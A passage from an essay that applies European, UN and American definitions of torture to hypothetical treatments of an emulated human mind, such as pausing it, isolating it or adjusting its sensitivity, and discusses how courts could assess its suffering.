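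The European answer is easier to defend. Bradley and Saad list brainwashing and inflicting suffering as separate wrongs, and they object to brainwashing because it bypasses the victim's normal ways of forming beliefs. Treatment can be very wrong for that reason without being torture.

In the sixth case, the officers stop the courier for a month without warning. Philosophers dispute what this would be like. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes Shiller, who asks whether an experience would stretch or the subject would feel nothing if someone paused the computation partway through for a thousand years. On the standard account, a computation is a series of steps whose duration doesn't matter, so a month between two steps should add nothing to the experience. Others think correct timing is part of some computations. Even if they are right, this gives us no particular reason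 to think a paused mind suffers.

Mogensen mentions that consciousness might hold each moment until the next one replaces it, as a screen holds an image. If an emulation worked like that, and the officers paused it for a month while it was in agony, that instant of agony might last the whole month. Mogensen doesn't apply the idea to paused computers, and there is no evidence that they would behave this way, but it would still be sensible never to pause a mind that is in pain.

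The case in the table assumes that the courier experiences nothing while paused. The nearest human equivalent is keeping a prisoner under anaesthetic for a month, which would be a serious abuse, though partly because it is medically dangerous. A European court might call the pause degrading because the officers treated a person as equipment to switch off when not needed. A lawyer could argue under Melzer's definition that the officers had completely suspended the courier's capacity and autonomy. But the courier got both back intact, so the pause would be hard to call severe mental harm. It also caused no prolonged harm, which the American statute requires.

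The courier may suffer when it learns what happened. It might discover that it missed a funeral, or that its family had assumed it was dead. That distress counts from the moment it begins. If the officers had told the courier about the pause beforehand, it might also have been terrified of never waking, and the case would have been closer to the second one.

### Where the tests disagree

The European Court and the UN report mostly disagree about the first two cases, because only the Court distinguishes between degrees of severe suffering. In the fifth case, they disagree about whether any suffering is necessary.

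The American statute differs from both, with strange results. It might cover a painless edit but not twenty days of darkness. Officers who wanted only to avoid prosecution under it would be safer isolating the courier and then restoring it from backup, so that no mental harm lasted. That treatment would be torture by the UN report's standard.

### What if someone can adjust the prisoner's sensitivity?

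All these grades compare the courier with a human being. A critic could object that the comparison is worthless for a mind with adjustable settings. An engineer might reduce the courier's need for company until twenty days of silence hardly bothered it, or increase its fear until a switched-off radio was unbearable. Judges who imagined a human in its place would overestimate its suffering in the first case and underestimate it in the second.

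The objection is a good one against a court that looks only at the method. But human beings vary too, and courts don't have to assume they are all alike. Melzer wants courts to assess each technique by its effect on the particular victim. Human experience is a reasonable starting point for a faithful emulation with its original settings, because its builders copied the mechanisms that make people suffer. Once the court learns from the log that somebody changed those settings, it should rely less on the human comparison and more on evidence about the particular emulation.

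There could be plenty of that evidence. Emma's makers can tell from her brain states and her own reports that their methods cause stress, anxiety and fear, and the same kind of record would help a prosecutor. The courier also remembers a human life, so it could say whether the darkness was worse than its worst night before the scan, although this would be less reliable if the officers had edited its memories too. The court should not test the claim by putting a fresh copy through the same treatment, because it would be torturing that copy if the claim were true.

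Who changed the settings also matters. If the courier dulled its own fear before its capture, the court should accept that it suffered less. If the officers made it more sensitive, they are responsible for all the extra suffering. If they dulled its feelings to treat it more harshly, the court should grade whatever suffering remained and treat the dulling as a separate wrong, much like the rewriting in the fifth case.

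Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against mistaking working rules for basic principles, because working rules depend on facts about human life that may not hold for other minds. The 15-day limit on solitary confinement is a working rule. If a mind needs more or less company than humans do, a court should set aside the 15-day figure and apply the limit's purpose, which is to prevent severe suffering.

A court only has to decide whether the courier suffered enough to meet the threshold, so a mistake about its sensitivity won't always change the grade. If officers sent pain signals far stronger than any human could feel, the human comparison would understate the pain, but the court would still grade the treatment as torture. A wrong grade is most likely near the threshold, in the cases of isolation and threats, where judges already struggle to grade the suffering of human prisoners.
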